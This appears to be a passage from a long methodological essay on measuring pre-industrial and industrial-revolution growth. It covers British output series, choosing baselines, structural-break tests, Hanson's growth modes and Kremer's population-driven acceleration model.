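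The reply shows that Britain could have exported a wide range of goods under the Crafts-Harley view, but it does not rule out progress in the other industries. The simulated output of the same miscellaneous manufactures grew 2.8-fold, compared with roughly fourfold in the historical estimates, and some of the progress that Temin had in mind may explain part of the difference.

Later work has mostly supported slow growth. *Productivity Growth during the English Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2000) estimated productivity from the prices of labour, capital and land instead of from quantities. This works because all income from production goes to workers and the owners of capital and land, so if an economy produces more from the same resources, the payments to those resources must rise relative to the prices of goods. The paper found that productivity growth was close to zero from 1770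 to 1800 and accelerated from 1800 to 1830.

One later correction did favour the older view. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2014) used new evidence that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he and others had assumed. Fewer workers must then have joined industry afterwards, so more of the growth in industrial output came from higher output per worker. Crafts concluded that industrial labour productivity grew faster than research in the 1980s had suggested, but more slowly than earlier writers claimed. His review of the field, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), still describes a gradual acceleration and rejects the idea of a take-off.

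### Extending the British series to 1270

If Britain entered the industrial revolution richer than historians had thought, it must have grown earlier. Broadberry and his co-authors looked for this growth when they extended the series back to 1270. Broadberry explains how they did it in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*. For medieval farming, they used manor officials' accounts of crops and animals. They took iron production from a reconstruction of every blast furnace and its years of operation, and tin production from the duties producers paid. For construction, they combined records of cathedral building with estimates of housebuilding, and for printing, they counted book titles.

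The resulting estimates put medieval England's output well above the figure given by Angus Maddison, who compiled the most widely used historical estimates of world output. The higher starting level implies more gradual growth since then.

The longer series also changed what needed explaining. Broadberry argues that the industrial revolution had more to do with an end to long spells of decline than with faster growth. An economy that grows by 1% in six years of every ten and shrinks by 1% in the other four grows by about 0.2% a year on average. If output stays flat in the bad years instead of shrinking, the average triples to 0.6%, although the good years are no better than before. A historian with one estimate per century would see only that growth had tripled.

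Another historian, Gregory Clark, produced a very different series for the same country by adding up incomes instead of output. Most wage records give daily pay, so calculating yearly income requires knowing how many days people worked. Clark assumed that this number stayed constant, but Broadberry and his co-authors concluded that it rose from the period after the Black Death to the industrial revolution. Later research comparing daily wages with yearly contracts supported their conclusion.

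Clark's series is built on the assumption that the number of days worked per year stayed constant, so it follows daily wages closely and shows little long-run growth before 1850. If a labourer's daily wage stayed the same while his working year rose from 200 days to 300, his real income would rise by half, but the series would not show the increase. Omitting this growth makes the later rise look more sudden.

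### World output before 1500

No other country has records as rich as Britain's, except perhaps the Netherlands, and estimates for the whole world are far weaker. Maddison's figures from before 1820 cover only a few benchmark years, and Broadberry calls them "controlled conjectures". Maddison was open about these weaknesses and hoped that publishing his figures would provoke someone to find better ones. Many economists instead used his figures as they were. Clark has listed papers in leading journals, including the *American Economic Review*, that used them inappropriately to test theories of growth.

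Where direct records are thin, historians often estimate output from food consumption and the size of towns. They begin with the identity

farm output = r × c × N

where r is the ratio of food production to food consumption, c is consumption per person and N is population. They infer c from incomes and prices. For early modern Europe, one standard version assumes that a 10% rise in real income raises food consumption per person by 5%, and that a 10% rise in the price of food lowers it by 6%. Total output is then

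total output = farm output ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of output from outside farming. Historians usually take u from the share of people who live in towns, sometimes with an allowance for higher productivity there.

Suppose food output per person stays constant while the town share rises from 10% to 20%. The formula gives a 12.5% rise in output per person (0.9/0.8 − 1), though nobody has measured what the towns produced. If cloth-making had spread through the villages instead, the formula would have shown no growth.

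Some researchers now attach margins of error to their estimates. Under one common scheme, a "good" figure is within 5% to 15% of the truth and a "conjecture" could be off by more than 25%. Broadberry lists estimates for the Netherlands before 1510 as rough and those for Japan before 1150 as conjectures. Even good figures leave a lot of uncertainty about growth. If two estimates a century apart are each wrong by 10% in opposite directions, the growth rate between them is wrong by 0.2 percentage points a year, which is more than the growth rate of English output per person before 1700.

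For earlier periods, a world output series is largely a population series, because compilers multiply estimated population by an assumed income per person, usually not far above the subsistence level of 400 dollars. Broadberry's more recent figures for the eleventh century are about 723 dollars for Britain and around 1,000 dollars for China. If an economy's income per person started at 800 dollars instead of 400, it doubled one fewer time to reach its later level.

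The population estimates are no more reliable. Michael Kremer's 1993 paper, the classic argument that growth accelerates as the world economy gets larger, used population figures that start before farming began. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tried to trace these figures to their source. As far as he could tell, those for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, a period covering most of the history of farming, all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

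The estimate for AD 1 is especially important because it marks the end of one long period of growth and the start of the next. Typical published figures put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,135 years in the second, so growth clearly accelerated.

But if there were 255 million people in AD 1, one and a half times as many, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,035 years, which means growth slowed. An error of only 36% would make the two rates equal. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano accepted that an error of this size or larger was plausible. He thought discarding the figure should mainly make people less certain, because doing so removes evidence for continuous acceleration but adds little evidence for the alternative.

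### Population estimates from radiocarbon dates

Radiocarbon dates give archaeologists a source of population data that does not depend on guesses about ancient numbers. Archaeologists date charcoal, seeds and bones by measuring how much of their radioactive carbon has decayed. Some then count the dated finds from each century and use the count as an index of population, assuming that more people leave more remains.

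Such counts can show whether a region's population probably rose or fell, and roughly when. They are most convincing over a few centuries in which people lived in much the same way. They do not give the number of people, and a count for one valley or country is weak evidence about world population.

Radiocarbon estimates are least reliable at the times that matter most for a theory of growth. Suppose a group takes up farming and settles in permanent villages, and over 500 years each person comes to leave twice as much datable material. The count would double even if the population did not change. That would look like growth of 0.14% a year, several times the world average for the period in the figures above. Christiano distrusted the estimates because people were changing both how they lived and what they left behind.

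Decay and destruction of remains also bias estimates of growth. If a constant fraction of old remains disappears each century, the count understates early populations and overstates the growth rate by the same amount throughout, so it does not create a false acceleration. But if most of the loss happens soon after burial, remains from recent periods will not yet have gone through all of it, and growth will appear to speed up towards the present.

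Garfinkel examined several archaeological datasets and found that the best-grounded evidence was at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration. The radiocarbon series often contain isolated bursts of fast growth before AD 1. Christiano replied that the bursts come at different dates in different series and look like what a noisy process of continuous acceleration would produce. He did not expect any of these datasets to settle much alone, except possibly the historical population series for China. He thought that series was compatible with his view after allowing for noise.

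### Checks to run before testing for a break

Yearly figures often rest on much less frequent observations, so a researcher should find out which values were observed and which were filled in. Broadberry and van Leeuwen had estimates of coal output only once a decade and used Hoffmann's old series to fill in the years between. They had livestock numbers for a few benchmark years after 1750 and filled in the rest from sales at London's Smithfield market. They had two estimates of Scotland's population before 1801, for 1700 and 1750. Crafts and Mills placed their break after 1781 using a later series built from much of the same material, so we should be less confident about the exact year than about the decade.

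Straight-line interpolation can create breaks. Suppose growth rises from 0.1% to 0.5% a year in 1600, but the compiler has output estimates only for 1000, 1500 and 1700 and assumes constant growth between them. The series will show growth of 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700. A statistical test could then find a break in 1500, a century too early and half the true size.

The choice of end years can matter almost as much. In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's yearly data, British output per person grew by 0.25% a year between 1801 and 1830. Using ten-year averages around those dates gives 0.42%. Checking whether growth rates add up also helps catch mistakes. One table in Broadberry's chapter gives 0.12% a year for the growth of total output from the 1850s to 1870, but its growth rates for population and output per person add up to 2.12%. The 0.12% is almost certainly a misprint, and copying it into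 a dataset would make British growth appear to collapse.

It helps to know which year the weights come from and to recalculate the result with different ones. Broadberry and van Leeuwen's series switches from 1759 weights to 1801 weights at 1780, just when growth seems to jump, but the switch did not create the jump. Industry's weight falls at that point, from 38.6% to 31.9%, and keeping the old weights would make total output grow by about 1.6% a year from 1780 to 1801, slightly faster than the published 1.54%.

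Compilers may have assumed the pattern being tested, and this is the hardest thing to check. Clark assumed a constant working year, which lowered his estimate of growth before industrialisation. Deane and Cole's rule for estimating commerce carried any acceleration in industry into that sector too. Compilers of ancient population figures often relied on their own ideas of how populations grow, so a theory of growth that fits their figures may only be fitting those ideas. Kremer's figures before 400 BC are the extreme case. They come from one paragraph, and a growth model's fit to them cannot be stronger evidence than that paragraph.

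## Choosing the reference period

After choosing an output series, a researcher must decide which earlier years to compare the transition with. For British total output, this choice alone can make the same acceleration look threefold or thirtyfold.

### British growth against several baselines

On the straight-line trend that Crafts and Mills fitted, English total output was flat from 1270 until the Black Death, which cut it by 27%. Output then shrank by 0.15% a year until 1476, grew by 0.60% a year from 1477 to 1781, and grew by 2.04% a year from 1782 to 1913. The table compares the 1782–1913 rate with several possible baselines. The averages for longer periods are calculated from the same trend.

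| Baseline | Growth per year | Growth after 1781 as a multiple | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1477–1781 | 0.60% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 1353–1781 | 0.38% | about 5 | 1.7 |
| 1348–1781, including the plague | 0.31% | about 7 | 1.7 |
| 1270–1347 | 0% | no finite multiple | 2.0 |
| 1353–1476 | −0.15% | meaningless | 2.2 |
| A farming economy that doubles every 1,000 years | 0.07% | about 29 | 2.0 |

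The multiples vary so much because the earlier growth rates are close to zero, and dividing by a small number magnifies small differences. The rise in percentage points varies much less. The years-ahead measure has the same problem. By 1870, British output was 210 years ahead of the 0.60% trend, but about 2,500 years ahead of a trend that doubles every 1,000 years.

The 0.60% baseline is the natural one for asking whether Britain's own growth changed around 1781. The thousand-year doubling time is better for asking how far industrial Britain had moved from the usual pace of farming societies. Measured by ratios, more of that acceleration happened before 1781 than after. Growth of 0.60% was already almost nine times the rate of the farming economy in the last row, and the later rise multiplied it by another 3.4.

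This is awkward for a phase transition view that dates the change to the late eighteenth century. Defenders of that view could put the start earlier, perhaps in the seventeenth century, but the transition would then have lasted much longer. They could also argue that 0.60% is higher than the normal growth rate before industrialization, because England spent much of the period recovering from the plague.

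### Recovery and peak-to-peak comparison

The recovery matters a lot for total output. In the series Crafts and Mills used, England had 4.72 million people in the early fourteenth century, 3.12 million in the 1550s and 5.20 million in 1700. About three quarters of the increase between the 1550s and 1700 only brought the population back to its earlier level. On the fitted trend, total output did not regain its pre-plague level until about 1560, so more than 80 of the 305 years over which the 0.60% rate is measured were years of recovery.

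A common remedy is to measure from one peak to a later one instead of from a low point. England's total output grew by 0.31% a year between the eve of the plague and 1781, about half the rate measured from 1477 to 1781. Compared with this peak-to-peak rate, the later acceleration was almost sevenfold. The peak-to-peak rate is a better estimate of long-run growth across the plague, but it averages over a collapse, a long decline and a recovery, so it may not be a rate that any English generation experienced.

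For output per person, the plague instead raises the baseline, because it increased the level by 36% without changing the trend growth rate. Crafts and Mills's trend implies average growth of about 0.20% a year from 1270 to 1822, and more than a quarter of that growth came from the plague's one-time effect. Without that effect, the average is 0.14%. Trend growth after 1822 was 1.03% a year, so growth accelerated fivefold if the baseline includes the jump and sevenfold if it does not.

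Leaving out the plague years is therefore reasonable for output per person, but it does not correct the baseline for total output, because the population took centuries to recover.

### Separating productivity from population

After a plague, real wages are an even more misleading measure of technical progress than output. A researcher who relied on English wages would find great progress from 1300 to 1450 and decline from 1450 to 1600, although wages rose and fell mostly because the number of workers sharing the land changed.

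Bouscasse and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in 2025, separate the two influences with a labour demand curve. In its simplest form it is

ln W = constant + ln A − α × ln L

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, L is labour and α measures how strongly more workers push down wages. If only the population changes, wages and population move along a fixed line when both are plotted as logarithms. If productivity rises, the whole line shifts upward. The English data stay close to one line until about 1630 and then move above it.

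They estimate α by comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death caused nearly all of the change. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their level before the plague. This gives α = 0.70. At that value, the 32% fall in population that they estimate the Black Death caused would raise wages by about 31% even if productivity did not change.

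Next, they subtract the effect of population from the wage in every decade, which leaves an estimate of productivity. Finally, they separate lasting changes in productivity from temporary ones, such as those caused by weather, and estimate the average growth of the lasting part.

For English population before 1540, Bouscasse and colleagues used the trend that Gregory Clark had calculated directly from the records of villages and manors. Clark made assumptions about productivity to produce his finished population series, so using that series would have built an answer about productivity into the data.

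Their full model also explains how population responds to income:

change in ln N per decade = constant + γ × ln(real income) + shocks

N is population, and γ measures how much faster it grows when people are richer. This equation helps distinguish a plague from an improvement in productivity. A plague cuts the population and raises wages at once, and then both gradually return to their old levels. An improvement in productivity also raises wages at once, but leaves the population unchanged at first. The population then grows until it pushes wages back down, and stays larger than before.

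Population growth responded weakly to real income, rising by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade when income doubled. At that rate, England would have taken an estimated 115 years to make up half of a population loss if the number of days people worked per year varied, and 356 years if it was constant. On either estimate, any baseline from the three centuries after 1348 includes a good deal of recovery.

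The method assumes that employers competed for workers and paid them according to what they added to output. If employers held wages down by a constant proportion, the estimates of productivity growth would not change. But if labour markets gradually became freer, wages would have risen for that reason too, and the estimates would overstate productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think this bias is small because the change was probably slow. They chose the wages of unskilled building workers partly because this work was more voluntary than that of peasants bound to a manor. Series for farm labourers and craftsmen gave similar results.

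### How certain is the break in 1600?

The model allows average productivity growth to change once between 1550 and 1800 and again in 1810. It assigns a probability to each possible date for the earlier change. This probability is very low before 1590, jumps in 1600, stays high in 1610 and 1620, and then falls.

The simple version of the model gives a 59% probability that the change came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. The fuller versions also give 1600 as the most likely date. "Productivity growth began in 1600" is thus shorthand for a date somewhere in the seventeenth century, most likely near its start.

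These probabilities also depend on the assumption that growth changed in a single jump. If productivity growth had risen gradually through the century, the model would still have divided the probability among possible jump dates. The simple version estimates growth of 3.2% per decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. These estimates could reflect a gradual rise, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence of one.

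The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is more precise, with a 95% interval from −1% to 1% per decade, but this range includes slow positive growth. Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, and Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that their data are compatible with that rate.

A small amount of growth before 1600 makes a large difference to the ratio. Their preferred estimate for 1810 to 1860 is 5% per decade, which is 2.5 times the 2% of 1600 to 1800. If growth before 1600 was zero, there is no finite ratio between the 1810 to 1860 rate and the pre-1600 rate. If it was 0.4% per decade, growth increased about twelvefold, and if it was 1%, growth increased fivefold.

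Even the 2.5-fold figure is uncertain. The 95% interval is 1% to 4% for the earlier rate and 3% to 8% for the later one. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since rates that round to 2% and 5% could have a ratio from about 1.8 to 3.7.

### Land and the size of the second break

The estimate for the nineteenth century depends most on how the model treats land, which mattered less as coal and steam engines spread. Between 1700 and 1850, coal consumption in England and Wales rose twentyfold, while energy from all other sources rose by about 70%.

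Land rents rose only modestly after 1760. If land had remained as important to production as before, the growth of the workforce and of capital should have made it extremely valuable. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that the share of production that depended on land fell sharply. In the full model, the exponent on land falls from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 in 1860, while the exponents on capital and labour rise.

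The declining importance of land reduces the productivity growth needed to explain wages. The English population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If nothing else had changed, that growth would have cut wages by about 57% with the old importance of land, or about 41% with its importance in 1860. Wages actually rose, and explaining that rise requires much more productivity growth if land is assumed to have kept its old importance.

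Three versions of the model in the published paper make the effect clear.

| Version | 1600 to 1800, per decade | After 1810, per decade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% | about 5 |
| Capital added, importance of land fixed | 3% | 16% | about 5 |
| Capital added, importance of land falling | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |

In the last version, the exponents on land, capital and labour change too, so the number A in the production function can no longer measure productivity. The model instead measures productivity growth by how much more one decade's technology would produce than the previous decade's, using the same land, capital and labour. It calculates this with each decade's inputs and takes the geometric average of the two results.

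The break of 1810 looks smaller in this version because the model attributes part of it to a change in the structure of production, which was still part of the industrial revolution. Production came to depend less on land largely because of the steam engine, so someone measuring how quickly the economy's productive power changed might reasonably count that shift as technical progress. The 5% estimate might be preferable for judging whether invention itself sped up. Bouscasse and colleagues say the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants.

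### How the estimates changed between drafts

The study's history is a useful check on its precision. In June 2021 Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that productivity growth rose from 4% to 18% per decade in 1810. They described the industrial revolution as revolutionary and said their view was closer to the traditional one than to Crafts and Harley's. They also argued that such sharp shifts were evidence against theories in which growth rises gradually as the population produces more ideas.

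By March 2023, Bouscasse and colleagues had added capital to their model and allowed land to become less important. In that version, growth rose from 3% to 6% around 1760, and they attributed much of the faster growth in output to land rather than productivity. The published version keeps this explanation, but it assumes a constant working year in its main estimate and puts the second break back at 1810.

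| Version | Growth after 1600, per decade | Growth after the second break, per decade | Productivity in 1850 (1500 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | 4% until 1810 | 18% | 5.4 |
| 2023 draft | 3% until 1760 | 6% | 2.3 |
| Published in 2025 | 2% until 1800 | 5% | 1.95 |

The finding of no growth before 1600 and some growth afterwards survived every revision. The later break was much less robust, as the estimate of growth after that break fell by more than two thirds, far below the 2021 interval of 12% to 23%. Such an interval covers uncertainty about the numbers within a model but not the possibility that the model leaves out a major factor, in this case the falling importance of land.

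Confidence in the earlier date also fell. The 2021 draft said the data clearly rejected breaks before 1590 or after 1640, but the simple model in the published paper gives a 41% probability to dates from 1640 onward. Someone who read only the first draft would have been too confident about both the date and the size of the change.

### Earlier booms that ended

Before industrialisation, some societies grew quickly for a century or more and then stopped. The historian Jack Goldstone calls these episodes "efflorescences". Bouscasse and colleagues take examples from him, including ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch golden age.

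Their model can produce a boom of this kind. A steady improvement in productivity first raises wages quickly, but population growth gradually catches up and wages level off. The long-run wage is

ln(long-run wage) = μ ÷ (α × γ) + constant

where μ is productivity growth per decade. With their preindustrial estimates and a varying working year, productivity growth of 3% per decade eventually doubles wages. Growth of 6% multiplies them by four.

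Suppose productivity begins to grow by 3% per decade, and half of the remaining gap to the new wage level closes every 115 years. Wages rise by about 37% in the first century, 19% in the second and 10% in the third. Productivity grows at the same rate throughout, but a researcher who used the first century as a baseline would conclude that wages normally grow by 0.31% a year, while one who used the third would conclude that they grow by 0.09%.

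The decline can also be slow. If productivity growth stops after three centuries, wages take another 115 years to lose half of their gain, so their fall reflects an improvement that ended long before.

This affects how much we can learn about industrialisation from the early growth of a rich region. Three centuries of rising wages do not show that growth had become permanent. In the same model, productivity growth of 6% per decade would raise wages eighteenfold in the long run given land's importance in 1860, compared with fourfold given its importance before industrialisation. The fall in land's importance therefore made growth much easier to sustain, even where it added little to measured productivity growth.

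Bouscasse and colleagues estimated their model only for England, so the calculation shows that long booms were possible under such conditions, but not that Song China or Rome followed this path. Researchers now have better data for comparing England with its neighbours. *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015) presents yearly output per person for six European countries.

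Modern growth looks less exceptional when compared with a past boom than with the stagnation that followed it. The baseline should therefore include complete episodes of growth and decline where the data allow. Otherwise, the researcher should explain why one phase is the right comparison.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline uses the same years for every comparison, while a moving baseline compares each period with the one just before it. The choice between them can even change which break appears largest. In Crafts and Mills's trend for output per person, the growth rate changes three times after the plague.

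| Year of change | New growth rate | Multiple of the previous rate | Multiple of the rate before 1663 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1663 | 0.84% | 28 | 28 |
| 1707 | 0.27% | 0.3 | 9 |
| 1822 | 1.03% | 3.8 | 34 |

With a moving baseline, the change in 1663 is by far the largest, and growth slows in 1707. With a fixed baseline, growth after 1822 is 34 times the rate before 1663. That multiple is very uncertain. The earlier rate was 0.03% a year, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.06%, so the multiple could be as low as 17 and has no upper limit.

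The burst of growth after 1663 also makes it hard to choose a baseline for the industrial revolution. Growth after 1822 was only 1.2 times as fast as in 1663–1707, but almost four times as fast as in 1707–1822. From 1663 to 1822 as a whole, growth averaged 0.43% a year, and growth after 1822 was 2.4 times as fast. A researcher who uses this longer period is less likely to mistake a temporary boom, or the slower growth that followed it, for the normal rate.

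Many researchers use a moving baseline of fixed length, such as the previous hundred years. On the trend for British total output, growth after 1781 is 3.4 times that of the previous century. For growth after 1831, the multiple is only about 1.5, because half of the previous century falls in the faster period. By 1881 the multiple is 1, because the entire baseline falls in the faster period.

A moving baseline, which compares each period with the one before it, is useful for detecting new changes but can hide a long acceleration. If the growth rate doubled every century, growth in each century would be only twice as fast as in the last, but after three doublings it would be eight times as fast as in the first. A moving baseline is suitable for asking whether people would have noticed an unusual change in their own time. To measure how far growth had risen in total, a fixed baseline is more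 suitable.

### Testing for a break at a known date

A statistical test can help decide whether two periods really had different growth rates or whether yearly noise created the difference. The classic test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, requires a break date chosen in advance. For a change in average growth it works as follows:

1. Calculate the average growth rate over all n years. Square each year's deviation from it and add up the squares to get S₀.
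2. Calculate separate averages before and after the proposed date. Add up the squared deviations from these averages to get S₁.
3. Calculate F = (S₀ − S₁) ÷ (S₁ ÷ (n − 2)).

F is large if separate averages fit the data much better than a single one. Suppose growth averaged 0.6% a year for 100 years and 2.0% for the next 100, and the yearly rates typically differed from the average for their century by 5 percentage points, about the size of the unexplained yearly shocks in Crafts and Mills's series. S₁ is then about 4,950 and S₀ about 5,048, so F is 98 ÷ 25, or 3.9. This is just above the usual threshold, which an economy with no break would exceed only 5% of the time.

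Even with a century of data on each side, a threefold rise in growth can therefore be barely detectable when yearly rates are noisy. The simple formula also assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. F overstates the evidence for a break if good years tend to come in long runs, and understates it if output usually rebounds after a bad harvest.

Crafts and Mills did not use Chow tests because their series has several breaks, successive values are correlated, and the size of the yearly shocks changes over time.

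### Testing when the date is unknown

Most researchers do not know the date of a break in advance. They look at a graph, find the point where growth seems to change, and test for a break there. This makes the result look more significant than it is, because random variation will make some dates look like breaks and the researcher has picked the one that looks most like a break.

In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how to correct for this search. The researcher calculates F for every possible date, usually leaving out the first and last 15% of the years, and compares the largest value with a higher threshold, which is about 8.7 instead of 3.9 for one change in average growth. A researcher who kept the old threshold would find a break roughly 40% of the time in an economy without one.

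The F of 3.9 in the example above is barely enough if the researcher had an independent reason to choose the middle year, such as a new law, and far too little if the researcher found the year by searching. Choosing the year by eye also counts as searching, even if the researcher calculates F only once.

Crafts and Mills say that they chose their dates by eye. They started from the description of growth in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, checked nearby dates, and kept those that fitted best. They distrusted automatic methods for finding several breaks because statisticians had not fully established how these methods behave when values in successive years are correlated. They present their trends mainly as a description of growth.

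Because the break years were chosen by searching the data, the ordinary measures of uncertainty make the breaks look somewhat more certain than they are. The estimated rise in the growth of total output after 1781 is 48 times its standard error, so no plausible correction for searching would make it insignificant if the straight-line trends are right. The correction matters more for the exact year of the break and for smaller changes, such as the slowdown after 1707, which is between five and six times its standard error.

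The assumption of straight lines matters more than the search. Crafts and Mills also fitted a smooth trend whose slope can change every year. On this trend, growth of total output peaks at 2.41% a year in 1851, but the standard errors are about 0.8 percentage points, and no difference between periods is statistically significant at the usual level. Slope estimates from a flexible trend are much less certain because they rely mostly on nearby years, while a straight line uses centuries of data to estimate one slope.

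### Broken trends and random walks

A random walk can also appear to have breaks, because every shock has a permanent effect and output never returns to a fixed trend. A few decades of favorable shocks will look like a new and faster trend. Statisticians use a unit root test to check whether shocks are permanent, but the ordinary test often misclassifies a steady trend with a break as a random walk.

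When Crafts and Mills tested output per person after 1663 as a single period, they found no evidence against a random walk. When they divided the period at 1707 and 1822, they rejected a random walk in all three parts. They concluded that output usually returned to its trend after a shock, and that the trend changed only at a few dates.

This argument is partly circular, since the dates were chosen by looking at the same data. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews's 1992 test addresses this problem for a single break. It tries every possible date, allows the trend to change there, and keeps the date that gives the strongest evidence against a random walk. It then uses a stricter threshold than usual. If both the level and the slope may change, the test statistic must fall below about −5.1, compared with −3.4 for the ordinary test without a break.

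### Testing for several breaks

A test for one break can miss two in opposite directions, such as the rise in growth in 1663 and the fall in 1707. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding several breaks. The researcher sets a minimum length for each period, then has a computer find the best single date, the best pair of dates, the best three, and so on. The best dates are those that leave the smallest sum of squared deviations.

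Adding a break never worsens the fit, so the researcher also needs a rule for when to stop. One is to test whether each additional break improves the fit by more than a search through random data would. Another is to subtract a penalty from the fit for each break.

The number of breaks a model allows can affect their dates. Crafts and Mills mention an earlier study that allowed exactly two breaks in British output between 1270 and 2011, and placed them in 1582 and 1853. Their own trend for output per person ends in 1913 and changes in 1663, 1707 and 1822. The first acceleration differs by 81 years and the last by 31. The two studies use almost identical series over different periods, so their dates differ mainly because of the choice of model and sample.

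Bouscasse and colleagues report a probability for every possible date of the first break. This is more useful than a single best date with no range, because readers can see that 1610 is nearly as plausible as 1600.

### Rules for choosing and reporting a baseline

The following rules prevent most of these problems:

- Choose the baseline for a reason outside the growth figures, such as the end of a plague or a change in the law, and do so before calculating the later growth rate. If the series itself suggested the dates, say so and use a test that allows for the search.
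- Compare the same quantity in the same region. If British growth is compared with a typical farming society, the result includes whatever advantage Britain already had.
- Begin and end at similar points, such as two peaks. Report a one-time jump in level separately from the growth rate.
- Make the baseline long enough. If output at each end is typically 5% off its trend, the error in average growth is about 0.35 percentage points a year over 20 years, but 0.07 over a century.
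- Give results for a recent baseline and a much earlier one, with the growth rates and the difference in percentage points beside any multiple. If the earlier rate could be zero, give the smallest plausible multiple instead of a single number.
- Give a range of dates for the break, and repeat the calculation with at least one different model.

Trend growth in British total output rose by an estimated 1.4 percentage points around 1781, to 2.04% a year. The new rate was 3.4 times the rate since 1477 and almost seven times the average since the eve of the Black Death. The exact year is uncertain, and the estimate assumes that growth followed straight-line trends on either side of it.

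## Choosing the trend that growth is compared with

Using a straight line on a logarithmic graph as the trend assumes that the growth rate would otherwise have stayed constant. If growth was already speeding up, the same figures may contain no break.

World output in AD 1 was about $68 billion a year, based on rough estimates of 170 million people living at a subsistence income of $400 each. If output had kept doubling every 1,000 years, it would have reached about $275 billion by 2019. It actually reached $73.6 trillion, about 270 times as much.

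Now suppose the doubling time falls to a quarter whenever output grows about twelvefold. Output grew roughly 1,100-fold from AD 1 to 2019, so the doubling time should have fallen from 1,000 years to about 21. The most recent doubling, from 2000 to 2019, took 19 years. This acceleration is an enormous break from constant growth, but it is about what one would expect from the accelerating trend.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the twelvefold figure comes from a curve that David Roodman fitted to the same history. An accelerating trend needs other support, such as a reason to expect growth to speed up, or a good fit to periods not used to choose the curve.

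### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) estimated his growth modes from DeLong's (1998) world output series, which combined population figures with estimates of income per person. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, and the resulting series had 54 data points covering two million years.

In the simplest version of the model, world output is the sum of several parts, each growing at a constant rate. The fastest-growing part is tiny at first but eventually becomes the largest. Another version combines the parts more flexibly.

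| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, flexible version | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | not needed | not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson could not easily say what the 58-year mode was. It seemed to be needed only because growth rose too gradually to be described by a single switch from farming to industry. Without it, the simple sum fitted visibly much worse.

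The flexible version replaces the extra mode with a number that controls how gradual each transition is. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate of C is then a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, in which the new mode has the weight

w = y^a ÷ (x^a + y^a)

If a = 1, this is the simple sum, and each mode's weight is its share of output. A large a makes the switch sudden, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimated a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for industry. With those values, the weight of farming took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, roughly a hundredth of the previous mode's doubling time. The weight of industry takes about 430 years, almost half of the previous mode's doubling time, passing 10% around 1806 and reaching 90% in the 2230s.

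Even the best-known model of separate growth eras does not make the industrial revolution a sharp break. Hanson suggested that the transition to industry was smoother than the transition to farming because farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

Each version has eight parameters. The simple sum has a starting level and a growth rate for each of four modes. The flexible version has these for three modes, plus two values of a. The average error was 1.8% for the simple sum, 1.7% for the flexible version, and 10% for the best smooth hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

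A model with eight parameters can fit past data closely even if it is wrong, so Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The flexible version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth.

Growth since he wrote has been slower than either version predicted. Output doubled from 2000 to 2019, whereas the simple sum predicted about 2.4-fold growth and the flexible version 2.7-fold. The flexible version has the larger error because it puts the economy still in the middle of a transition to 6.3-year doublings.

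### Kremer's argument from ideas to growth

Hanson's modes describe when growth changed but not why. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived acceleration from two assumptions: that people have ideas and that technology limits population size.

As in the simple production function used earlier for England, income per person is A × (Z/N)^α, where A is now the level of technology, Z a fixed amount of land and N the population. When technology improves, the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. For income to end up where it started, N^α must grow by the same factor as A, so

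growth rate of N = growth rate of A ÷ α

If α is one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

The other half of the argument concerns where technology comes from. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

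growth rate of A = h × N

Here h is the research productivity of one person. Putting the two equations together gives

growth rate of N = (h ÷ α) × N

Population growth is proportional to population. While income per person stays near subsistence, the same is true of total output.

Kremer tested this on 37 periods of world population history, beginning one million years ago. He found that annual growth rose by 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people, and that population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. But this fit comes mostly from recent centuries, when growth rates were large enough to affect the result. If the rule held throughout, growth per billion people would be the same in every period. Kremer's population table gives the following figures.

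| Period | Growth in percentage points a year, per billion people |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 2.4 |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.21 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.28 |
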